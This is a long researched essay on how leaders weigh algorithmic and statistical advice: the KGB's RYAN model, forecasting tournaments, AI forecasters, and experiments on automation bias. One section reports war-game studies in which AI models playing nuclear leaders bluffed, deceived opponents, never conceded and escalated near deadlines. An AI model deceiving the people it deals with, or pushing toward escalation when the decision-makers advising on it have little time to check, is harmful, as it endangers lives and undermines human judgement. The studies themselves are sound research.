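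Because the score put factories and missiles on one scale, Politburo members could use it to spot a slow decline that individual ministries had reasons to play down. But it measured strength, and the leaders needed to know about American intentions. The KGB's analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. Under that assumption, improvements in California's computer industry made war more likely, even if no one in Washington wanted it.

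A leader who saw only the total also could not tell how much it depended on the weights, which reflected an analyst's opinion of what matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soviet military strength is 70 per cent of America's and Soviet economic strength is 20 per cent. If the two count equally, the score is 45. If military strength gets 70 per cent of the weight, the score is 55. If economic strength gets 70 per cent, the score is 35, and the generals would be warning that they can't protect the country.

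He also couldn't judge from the score whether an attack would make sense for the Americans. The Advisory Board cites American simulations, meant to approximate the model, in which Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed after a surprise attack. That is still about 1,500 warheads, though the shortfall would alarm a general with a list of targets. Robert McNamara's analysts had calculated that 200 large warheads would kill a fifth of the Soviet population, so the Soviet Union could still have destroyed the United States with a score of 45.

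### Why Soviet leaders wanted it

Soviet leaders might have had ten minutes to respond to a missile attack. They believed the Pershing II missiles NATO was about to base in West Germany would cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes, although the Americans said these missiles could not reach Moscow. In February 1983, the KGB told its stations abroad that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself. If the KGB could detect the decision, the leaders would gain a week's warning. Its cables said the leaders needed this time to prepare retaliation, but a CIA article claims they wanted it so they could strike first.

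Soviet leaders also remembered June 1941, when Germany invaded and found the Soviet army unprepared. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles (2020) notes that Stalin had received warnings but failed to act on them. A computer may have appealed to the next generation of leaders partly because, unlike an official with a career to protect, it would not soften bad news. Almost all of these leaders had trained as engineers, and the Advisory Board suspects that they found a scientific-looking number especially credible.

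The way Soviet leaders ran the programme suggests that they distrusted their own officials' judgement, though there is less direct evidence of this. Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB before becoming Soviet leader in November 1982, told a KGB conference in May 1981 that Ronald Reagan's new administration was preparing for war. Many of the KGB's senior specialists on America had serious doubts about his views. Headquarters sent its officers lists of things to watch for instead of asking these specialists to assess Reagan's intentions.

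### Reports that their authors did not believe

Andropov created a special institute within the KGB to draw up these lists and refused its request for more time. The results were odd, with officers having to monitor the movement of gold, expensive jewellery and rare paintings in New York. Miles found other signs listed in East German files, including unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials leaving dinners abruptly, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock.

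From February 1983, the KGB's stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. None of the political officers who worked on RYAN at the London station believed an attack was close. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

The station's officers kept sending reports. In March 1984 its chief told an officer to report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in southern England. They had read about the exercise in a British newspaper, but the report went to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. Someone also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list of warning signs,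 and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

Much of this probably comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He had reasons to make his story interesting, but the behaviour he described is easy to believe, because an officer lost nothing by sending a useless report and might have had to explain leaving something out if war broke out.

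The Advisory Board calls the result a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which the leaders' fear led them to demand reports, which increased their fear. Officers usually left out their sources, so Moscow could mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence that confirmed its suspicions.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this could mislead an analyst. Suppose that the chance of an American attack is one in 1,000, and that a certain sign appears in 90 per cent of fortnights before an attack and 50 per cent of ordinary ones. A single genuine sighting raises the chance only to about 1.8 in 1,000. Ten independent sightings would raise it to about one in four. But if the London station will send something every fortnight whatever happens, its ten reports contain no information about an attack, and the chance should stay at one in 1,000. Whatever the numbers, the mistake is to treat a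 report as evidence without asking whether the officer would have sent it anyway.

A modern AI system could easily do the RYAN model's arithmetic, but it would still need to know about the blood drives that nobody reported and about officers' fear of reporting nothing. The same problem would arise if American or Chinese agencies used AI to look for signs of each other's plans for military AI. A leader who suspected this problem could ask what the system would have concluded from an ordinary month's newspapers.

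### Whether anyone acted on the score

The dispute over RYAN's influence centres on Able Archer 83, an exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which NATO rehearsed releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviets monitored such exercises every year but reacted unusually strongly to this one. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, suspended other flights, kept some aircraft on 30-minute alert and moved nuclear weapons to units by helicopter. The Advisory Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found it hard to gauge how worried they were. American intelligence detected no large-scale preparations for war.

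The board also criticised two American intelligence estimates from 1984 that had confidently dismissed the scare. It wanted analysts to ask how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Even if Soviet claims of fear were probably propaganda, ignoring them could have been disastrous if the fear was real. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, had noticed the Soviet alert during the exercise and advised against raising American readiness in response. The board thought he and his colleagues had acted correctly, but on instinct.

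Miles thinks the Soviet leadership never expected an attack. He cites East German and Czechoslovak military reports that treated Able Archer as a routine exercise, and a spy at NATO headquarters who saw no preparations for war. The Politburo held an emergency meeting in September 1983 after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic business. Miles also says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the use of nuclear weapons, when a real attack would have been easiest to hide. The Advisory Board thought the alert ended by the 11th.

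Miles also doubts that RYAN was ready to use. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The KGB and its allies did not settle the list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, called the project a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official in Moscow, noted that American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet missiles, and thought his government should be just as sceptical of its own computers.

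This is hard to reconcile with a model that was running in 1979, unless the two accounts describe different parts of the programme. The Advisory Board's score compared national power, while Miles's documents mostly concern the warning signs and how a computer might combine them. The KGB could have had a working score by 1979 but still no usable alarm in 1983. But Miles does not mention the score, so the figure of 45 depends on the board's sources, most of which are still secret.

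Some writers still think the danger was serious. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) concluded that the scare was real, although Miles points out that it relied on Gordievsky's published testimony for its account of the Soviet reaction to Able Archer. Kaplan's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) argued from newly released State Department documents that the United States and the Soviet Union had come closer to nuclear war than historians knew. Miles repeated his opposing view a month later in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021).

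Miles has better evidence about the leadership because he uses records from the Soviet side, but that evidence has gaps. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and retired Soviet generals have reasons to deny that they panicked. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior general, told an interviewer in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, although the Advisory Board's sources quoted him as saying in 1984 that war was imminent.

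In July 1981, less than two months after Andropov told the KGB that America was preparing for war, he told the East German security minister that the Americans were "not willing to start a war". He thought they wanted enough military superiority to force the Soviet Union to give way without fighting. Perhaps he was reassuring an ally, or had exaggerated the danger to make his officers work harder. Either way, Andropov, who was most responsible for RYAN, did not consistently believe the warning he gave his staff.

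Soviet officers could also reject a machine's warning when they had only minutes to decide. On 26 September 1983, a satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement at once. The satellite system was separate from RYAN, but leaders who expected an attack would presumably have been slower to dismiss its alarm.

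No good public evidence shows that any Soviet leader acted on RYAN's score. The Advisory Board could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo, and found no sign of contingency plans based on it. Its study includes a claim, with the source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of the score falling below 40. Soviet forces took many precautions in these years, but in 1980, before Reagan took office and before Andropov's speech, the navy was already cutting the time it needed to launch missiles from submarines. Leaders who feared an American attack could have ordered such measures without any model.

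The timing also counts against the idea that leaders deferred to the score. The score was 45 in 1984, close to the danger line, yet the KGB's sense of urgency had begun to fade by the middle of that year, and in November the Soviet Union agreed to resume arms talks. A low score may have helped persuade leaders to negotiate, since it suggested they were losing the arms race, but they could see the state of their economy without it. When an officer from the London station raised RYAN with a senior colleague in Moscow in January 1985, the colleague swore at him. According to Miles, the KGB did not end the programme until late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

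## Whether proven forecasting accuracy won leaders over

No public evidence shows that the KGB ever checked the RYAN score against events, so Soviet leaders had little basis for deciding how much to trust it. In the 2010s, American intelligence agencies paid for a four-year tournament that scored thousands of people on their predictions about world politics. It produced methods that clearly beat the alternatives in the contest. If a proven record makes leaders defer, those methods should have gained influence in Washington.

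### How the Brier score works

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Suppose an analyst gives an 80 per cent chance to a ceasefire, which happens, and a 30 per cent chance to a coup, which does not. Her errors are 0.2 and 0.3, and her Brier score is the average of their squares (0.04 and 0.09), which is 0.065. A colleague who answered 50 per cent both times scores 0.25. Someone who was certain there would be a coup and no ceasefire scores 1, the worst possible result.

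Forecasters do best on this measure by giving their honest opinion. Someone who believes the chance is p but announces q can expect a score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term depends only on how unpredictable the event is. The second is a penalty for announcing any number other than p, and it treats overconfidence and underconfidence equally. A politician promoting a policy often gains by sounding surer than she is, as Jervis observed, but a forecaster who does the same loses points on average.

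Some researchers add up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), for example, a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.5 and the worst possible score is 2. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, when researchers call one group 30 per cent more accurate than another, they apparently mean that the first group's Brier score was 30 per cent lower. That percentage is the same on either scale.

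### The tournament of 2011–15

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds experimental research for the American intelligence agencies, ran the tournament. It chose five university and industry teams to compete, as researchers from one of them recall in Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. Each team recruited its own forecasters and could combine their answers however it liked. The questions concerned events whose outcomes would be known within months, so IARPA could score the forecasts.

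The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won easily. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's participants made about 199 events in the first two years. They were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, but most had no access to classified information. The project trained some of them, put some into teams, and each year moved the top 2 per cent, whom it called *superforecasters*, into elite teams.

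The project also gave more weight to people with good records and then *extremized* the combined forecast, pushing it away from 50 per cent. If ten people each know something different and all arrive at about 66 per cent, their combined knowledge probably justifies a higher number than any of them gave. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, put its lead over the four other teams at 35 to 72 per cent.

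### Whether amateurs beat analysts with secrets

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average intelligence analyst who could read intercepted messages. Tetlock later gave a similar figure. If this were true, a president would have good reason to replace part of his daily briefing with forecasts from volunteers.

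The main evidence comes from a 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues. They used 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, fewer than a fifth of which had closed when Ignatius wrote. They compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts on a classified network used points to buy and sell shares in possible events. If a share that pays 100 points when a coup happens trades at 30, the market's forecast of a coup is 30 per cent. The project's most accurate method beat this market by 34.7 per cent, scoring about 0.15 to the market's 0.23 on the scale that runs to 2. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.15 by always being 92 per cent sure, and about 0.23 by always being 87 per cent sure.

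The research consultancy Arb examined the claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, 2022). The winning method pooled forecasts from thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters, so it did not directly test the superforecasters. Goldstein's team also chose that method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2 per cent of it. More importantly, the project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when each group used its own prediction market. The simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

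Much of the 34.7 per cent therefore seems to come from the arithmetic, which the agencies could have applied to their own analysts' opinions. The tie between the two markets is still awkward for the agencies, because their analysts had secret intelligence while the other forecasters had newspapers. But analysts chose their own questions, and a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been making quick guesses about the price of the rouble. The tie therefore does not show that secret intelligence fails to help analysts forecast in their own fields.

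Presidents normally read reports rather than prediction markets, though. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the analysts' prediction market with such reports in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They took 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded reports and asked five experienced analysts who had not written the reports what probability each report implied. The market's average error was 0.302, against 0.416 for the reports. The market's access to fresher news does not explain the difference well, since its lead was smallest on the questions posted longest after a report came out.

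The analysts often disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their readings differed by 50 percentage points or more. One analyst could take a report to mean that an event was unlikely while another took it to mean that the event was probable. Such vagueness protects the people who write the reports and lets leaders find whichever answer they prefer.

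Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and found a serious flaw. The reports' accuracy scores partly reflected the accuracy of the analysts who read them. The five analysts had made their own forecasts before reading each report, and these closely matched the forecasts they then attributed to it. Across the five analysts, the accuracy of the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98.

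| Forecast | Mean Brier score (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| The readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| The readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| What the readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Answering 50 per cent every time | 0.250 |

The readers working alone did about as well as the market, which weakens the case for crowds. They did somewhat better after reading the reports, though they had also had more time to follow the news. When they moved their own forecast away from the report's, the change improved it in 32 of 37 cases. Stastny and Lehner conclude that a report's explanations can help a reader even where its forecasts do not. This supports using analysis as advice, since a leader may learn more by arguing with it than by adopting its conclusion.

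The market and the reports also gave too many false warnings. Only 8 of the 24 events that the reports seemed to rate 60 to 80 per cent likely happened, and only 4 of the 15 that the market put in that range. The market was more accurate overall, but a president who took its warnings at face value would have prepared for many crises that did not happen.

### What the agencies did with the results

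The intelligence market had thousands of registered participants and several hundred regular ones, but its forecasts never became a standard part of the reports that leaders read. The market closed in 2020. British officials had meanwhile set up their own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar. By spring 2021, about 1,300 people from 41 government departments and some allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it, according to The Economist. No published account describes a prime minister changing a decision because of one of those forecasts.

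Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed American national security professionals to find out why such accurate methods had made so little headway. The three main barriers they identified were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and limited knowledge of the platforms. Only the second concerns what leaders want. The other two operate inside the agencies and can keep a forecast from reaching a leader.

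*Keeping Score*, a 2021 white paper that Horowitz co-wrote for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a more technical reason. Prediction markets need many traders, but a classified market can admit only people with clearances. With few trades, prices go stale, and the market needs automated corrections to keep working. The white paper also warns about the *secrecy heuristic*, people's tendency to give secret information more weight than public information of the same quality. A leader who receives both a stolen document and a crowd's estimate will probably give the document more weight.

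Political embarrassment had already ended one forecasting market before anyone could test its accuracy. In July 2003 the Pentagon's research agency announced a Policy Analysis Market, which would have let traders bet on political events in the Middle East. Senators denounced it as gambling on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it a day after the announcement.

Barack Obama's experience in 2011 suggests why even an interested president might find probabilities frustrating. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, his advisers' estimates that bin Laden was there ranged from about 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent. Obama treated the question as a coin toss, and later told the journalist Mark Bowden that the numbers had disguised uncertainty instead of informing him. His complaint was reasonable, because he had no scored record of his advisers' forecasts to help him judge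 whose estimate to believe. The tournament would soon show how to build such a record.

### Weak demand or the wrong questions

Leaders may ignore accurate forecasts because accuracy is politically inconvenient, or because the forecasts do not help them decide anything. The second explanation usually gets too little attention. A tournament question needs a deadline and an outcome that nobody can dispute. Stastny and Lehner give the example of a fictional report that a country is at growing risk of widespread violence. The matching market question is whether fighting between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week before 1 January 2014. A 30 per cent answer to that question would not settle whether a foreign minister should evacuate the embassy or back one of the groups.

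Investors can act on forecasts more easily than national leaders can. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the AI forecasting firm Preseen, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers. A fund that estimates a 40 per cent chance of an event when the market price implies 30 can bet that afternoon without first persuading a coalition, and it keeps the profit if it is right. A prime minister who learns that the risk of a coup abroad has risen by ten points has no equivalent way to act on it.

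If the problem is that the questions don't match leaders' choices, leaders should start using forecasts once someone asks questions that do, such as whether a particular sanction would stop a particular shipment. If the problem is politics, those forecasts should be even less welcome, because they would make it clearer that a policy was going to fail. The record from 2011 to 2020 can't distinguish between these explanations, because the agencies rarely gave presidents such forecasts. It does show that accuracy alone was not enough to get a method through the bureaucracy, but not that leaders saw the evidence and rejected it.

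According to Long Now (2015), Tetlock was asked in 2015 whether the agencies would learn from the tournament. He gave a 70 per cent chance that national intelligence estimates would contain ten times as many numerical probabilities in 2025 as in 2005. Most of the estimates are secret, so outsiders cannot check his forecast, but the published ones still express probability mainly in words such as "likely".

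### AI forecasters catch up

Human superforecasters were also slow and expensive. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. AI systems have largely removed both problems, and over the past two years they have become about as accurate as human superforecasters.

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) introduced. It started with 1,000 questions sampled from a much larger bank. Software collects new questions every day from nine sources, including prediction markets, forecasting websites and series of real-world data. The questions are about future events, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters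 and 0.101 for the best language model, after adjusting for question difficulty. These scores are not comparable with the intelligence market's 0.188, because that market was scored on different and probably harder questions.

Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported in February 2026 that its professional forecasters were still ahead of every AI model. It projected that AI would overtake its wider community of users by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that this means the two are statistically indistinguishable, so either could still be slightly better.

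On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of competitors. Delo's Slovene report *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* lists questions from the tournament, including whether an American state or EU country would restrict building data centres, whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius, and what a barrel of Brent crude would cost.

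The win is impressive, but a tournament is a poor measure of small differences in skill. Preseen's AI came third in the spring cup and missed the top five in the summer one, although one of the firm's developers had meanwhile turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen and so has some interest in its reputation, calls such wins "more like exhibition results" than strict contests. Even so, he no longer believes, as he did a year earlier, that language models cannot compete with the best people on political questions.

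He attributes their success mainly to diligence. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week. The agents still sometimes misapply probability, and they cannot handle some web pages.

Speed of this kind matters to a government, because an assessment that takes a week is no use in a crisis that lasts 31 hours. The systems can also set out the reasoning behind each forecast, so a leader can question it. Governments have begun to take an interest. Mantic, a British forecasting firm, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If the barriers of the last decade were mostly practical, ministers should take up AI forecasts much faster than they took up crowd forecasts,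 but cheaper forecasts will change little if ministers simply dislike being given probabilities.

### What a forecasting score leaves out in a crisis

Wars between major powers are rare, so it is hard to establish how accurately a system forecasts them. Suppose the true risk of war in each of a series of crises is 10 per cent. One system reports 10 per cent every time, and another reports 1 per cent. Whenever a crisis ends peacefully, the second system gets the better score, a squared error of 0.0001 against 0.01. The chance that ten crises in a row end peacefully is about 35 per cent. If they did, then after perhaps decades the system that understates the risk would have the better record, and a leader who applied the seemingly sensible rule of following the system with the better record would rely on it.

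It would take hundreds of crises to reveal a difference in forecasting accuracy, and nobody wants that many. A leader therefore has to rely on the system's record with easier questions, such as elections and oil prices, and hope that the skill carries over. It may, but a system that forecasts oil prices very well can still misjudge what a frightened general will do.

Leaders also need to know what will happen if they act. Forecasters call questions of this kind *conditional* questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were working on a better test.

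Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead, because leaders do not choose their actions at random. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be bluffing or determined. Sending a convoy raises the risk of war from 5 to 10 per cent if he is bluffing, and from 40 to 60 per cent if he is determined. Suppose also that leaders usually guess right, and send convoys against 90 per cent of bluffing rivals but only 10 per cent of determined ones. War will then follow 15 per cent of convoys and about 37 per cent of decisions to send none. A system that reported those two numbers would score well for accuracy. A president who read them as advice would send the convoy, although it makes war more likely against either kind of rival.

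A causal forecast would compare sending a convoy with not sending one, holding everything else fixed, and give probabilities of 35 per cent and 22.5 per cent respectively. No one can score both halves of that forecast, because the president can take only one of the two actions. Curtis LeMay's prediction that the Soviets would not retaliate if Kennedy bombed Cuba never received a Brier score, because Kennedy did not bomb Cuba. An AI may have an excellent published record without ever having been scored on the question a president most wants to ask.

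Even with correct probabilities, a leader would still have to exercise what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement. Suppose that a blockade carries a 5 per cent risk of war and an 80 per cent chance of removing the missiles, while doing nothing carries a 2 per cent risk of war and leaves the missiles in place. Two well-informed presidents could choose differently because one fears war more and the other cares more about an ally's confidence. A system's record of accurate forecasts is not evidence that its recommendations balance those concerns as voters would want.

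### AI models in simulated crises

Some researchers have studied what AI models recommend in a crisis rather than how well they forecast. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published a benchmark of foreign policy decisions built from about 400 scenarios written by experts. They gave seven models the same scenarios and recorded how often each recommended escalation. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended it more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' advice also varied depending on which country they were advising.

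Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rankings are out of date. They still illustrate that models of similar ability can differ in how aggressive their advice is. A leader who can choose among several models may be choosing how aggressive the advice she receives will be, and she could do this without changing any facts or forecasts.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an actual action, so it could bluff. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

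In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out strategic attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or made a real concession, however badly it was losing, and threats provoked opponents more often than they deterred them. The models also reasoned skilfully about what their opponents believed and sometimes deceived them. Deadlines mattered a lot. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached.

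These results are alarming, but they don't show that AI advisers would recommend nuclear strikes 95 per cent of the time. No government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, despite many crises, so the games were evidently much more dangerous than the real world has been. Some of that danger may come from the models and some from scenarios that pushed both sides towards a showdown. Having people play the same games would help to separate the two. A model might also behave differently when giving options to an actual president than when playing a ruler in a game, and newer models have already replaced the three that Payne tested.

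The effect of deadlines is the most useful finding for a leader, because a deadline would also push her to approve a recommendation without checking it. If newer models behave as GPT-5.2 did, their advice would become more aggressive just as she ran out of time to question it. An ordinary forecasting tournament would not reveal this, because its questions stay open for weeks and nobody is harmed if the AI is wrong.

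Payne also cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025), which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave less room for human control. That would give a leader a reason to defer that is unrelated to accuracy. She might tell a rival that the decision is automated, hoping to make him back down. This works only if he believes her, and the surest way to convince him is to actually automate the decision.

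## Experiments on officers and officials given algorithmic advice

Tests of AI forecasts and of AI models in war games indicate what advice a leader might receive, but not what she would do with it. Experiments on people who receive advice from algorithms look mainly for two opposite mistakes. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output despite other evidence that should have raised doubt. In 2003 the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles failed in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) blames these accidents partly on crews' established practice of relying on the automatic settings. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice despite reason to think it is more accurate than a human's. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people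 on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, an air defence task. Cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. A supposed team member then gave an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether it was right. Each cadet first practised on five aircraft, learning immediately whether each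 answer was correct, and then classified ten more.

The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Score for knowledge of AI (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Changed their answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (easier rounds, adjusted) | 18% | 8% |

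In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture, so the researchers counted following wrong AI advice as automation bias. The last row adjusts for sex, age, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The switching rates are less certain, because Kahn and colleagues elsewhere give 11.6 per cent for the public and 6.5 per cent for the cadets. In both sets of figures, the public switched over 60 per cent more often than the cadets.

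The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality than the young public did. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in training, while the young public's rates were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets.

The public may have had good reason to switch, though. On a question with two possible answers, being right 52 per cent of the time is barely better than tossing a coin. Suppose that a participant with this record believes the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and that the two make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, she should think the AI is right with probability

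(0.8 × 0.48) / (0.8 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.52),

which is about 79 per cent, so she should switch. For someone as skilled as the average cadet the result is 54 per cent, and switching gains her very little. The AI in the experiment was in fact wrong about half the time, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Skill probably does not explain the whole difference between the groups, since it remained after the adjustment for practice scores.

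Kahn and colleagues also conclude that the two groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. This figure is hard to accept. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which left 516 rounds for the cadets. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and had an AI adviser in about 44 per cent of them, so there were only about 519 rounds with AI advice in total. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would then be counted as rejecting the AI's advice, so much of the supposed aversion may be agreement.

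The evidence that the cadets resisted wrong advice looks stronger, but the cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suspect it was West Point's training, which teaches all cadets to work with AI tools and to question them, but they admit they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, were mostly men, and took part three years after the public did, by which time many more people had used a chatbot. In the researchers' statistical model, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so if the training helped, it may have done so by building habits of checking rather than by teaching facts about AI.

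### Knowledge of AI and trust in it

The 702 young people came from Horowitz and Kahn's larger experiment, which had about 9,000 adult participants in the United States, China, Russia and six other countries. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one measure of background in AI. People with the least background switched their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a modest background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

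Their explanation is that complete beginners are wary, people who know a little overestimate both the technology and their own understanding of it, and people who know a lot recognise its limits. A low rate of switching could also come from stubbornness, but among participants who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI were better at telling good advice from bad, which supports their explanation. However, the far end of the curve depends on few people, as three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale where the highest score was 0.86, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

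People who knew more about AI also tended to trust it more, but trust had a separate effect. Participants with above-average trust in AI were much more likely to switch if the system had been extensively tested, while testing made little difference to those who distrusted AI. If leaders are similar, a published record of accuracy will mostly influence those who already trust AI.

Confidence also affected how often participants switched. Those with perfect practice scores switched about 20 per cent of the time on the advice of a well-tested AI and about 24 per cent on the advice of a well-tested human analyst. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that an AI's conclusion will be more persuasive when a trusted general or minister repeats it.

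### Selective adherence among civil servants

Participants had no personal reason to want an aircraft to be friendly or hostile. Officials who make decisions about people may prefer one answer, and may therefore follow advice only when it supports that answer, which is called selective adherence.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in the Netherlands. In their first experiment, participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This finding is narrow, because people who trusted both sources far too much would have produced the same result.

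The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference. Participants seem to have used the advice to support a belief they already held.

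The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and again found no automation bias, but this time they found no selective adherence either. The Netherlands had just been through a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using an algorithm that counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. The government resigned over it in January 2021. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants who knew what the study was about may also have taken care to give acceptable answers. The experiment does not show that civil servants are immune to these biases, since officials in the scandal had acted on an algorithm's output.

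### Elected politicians and unwelcome evidence

Experiments on politicians have found stronger signs of selective adherence, although the evidence shown to them did not come from AI. In November 2014 Martin Baekgaard and colleagues emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part. Some saw invented counts of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools and were asked which school did better. At one school 84 per cent of parents were satisfied and at the other 75 per cent, so there was only one right answer. Others answered a similar question about road maintenance.

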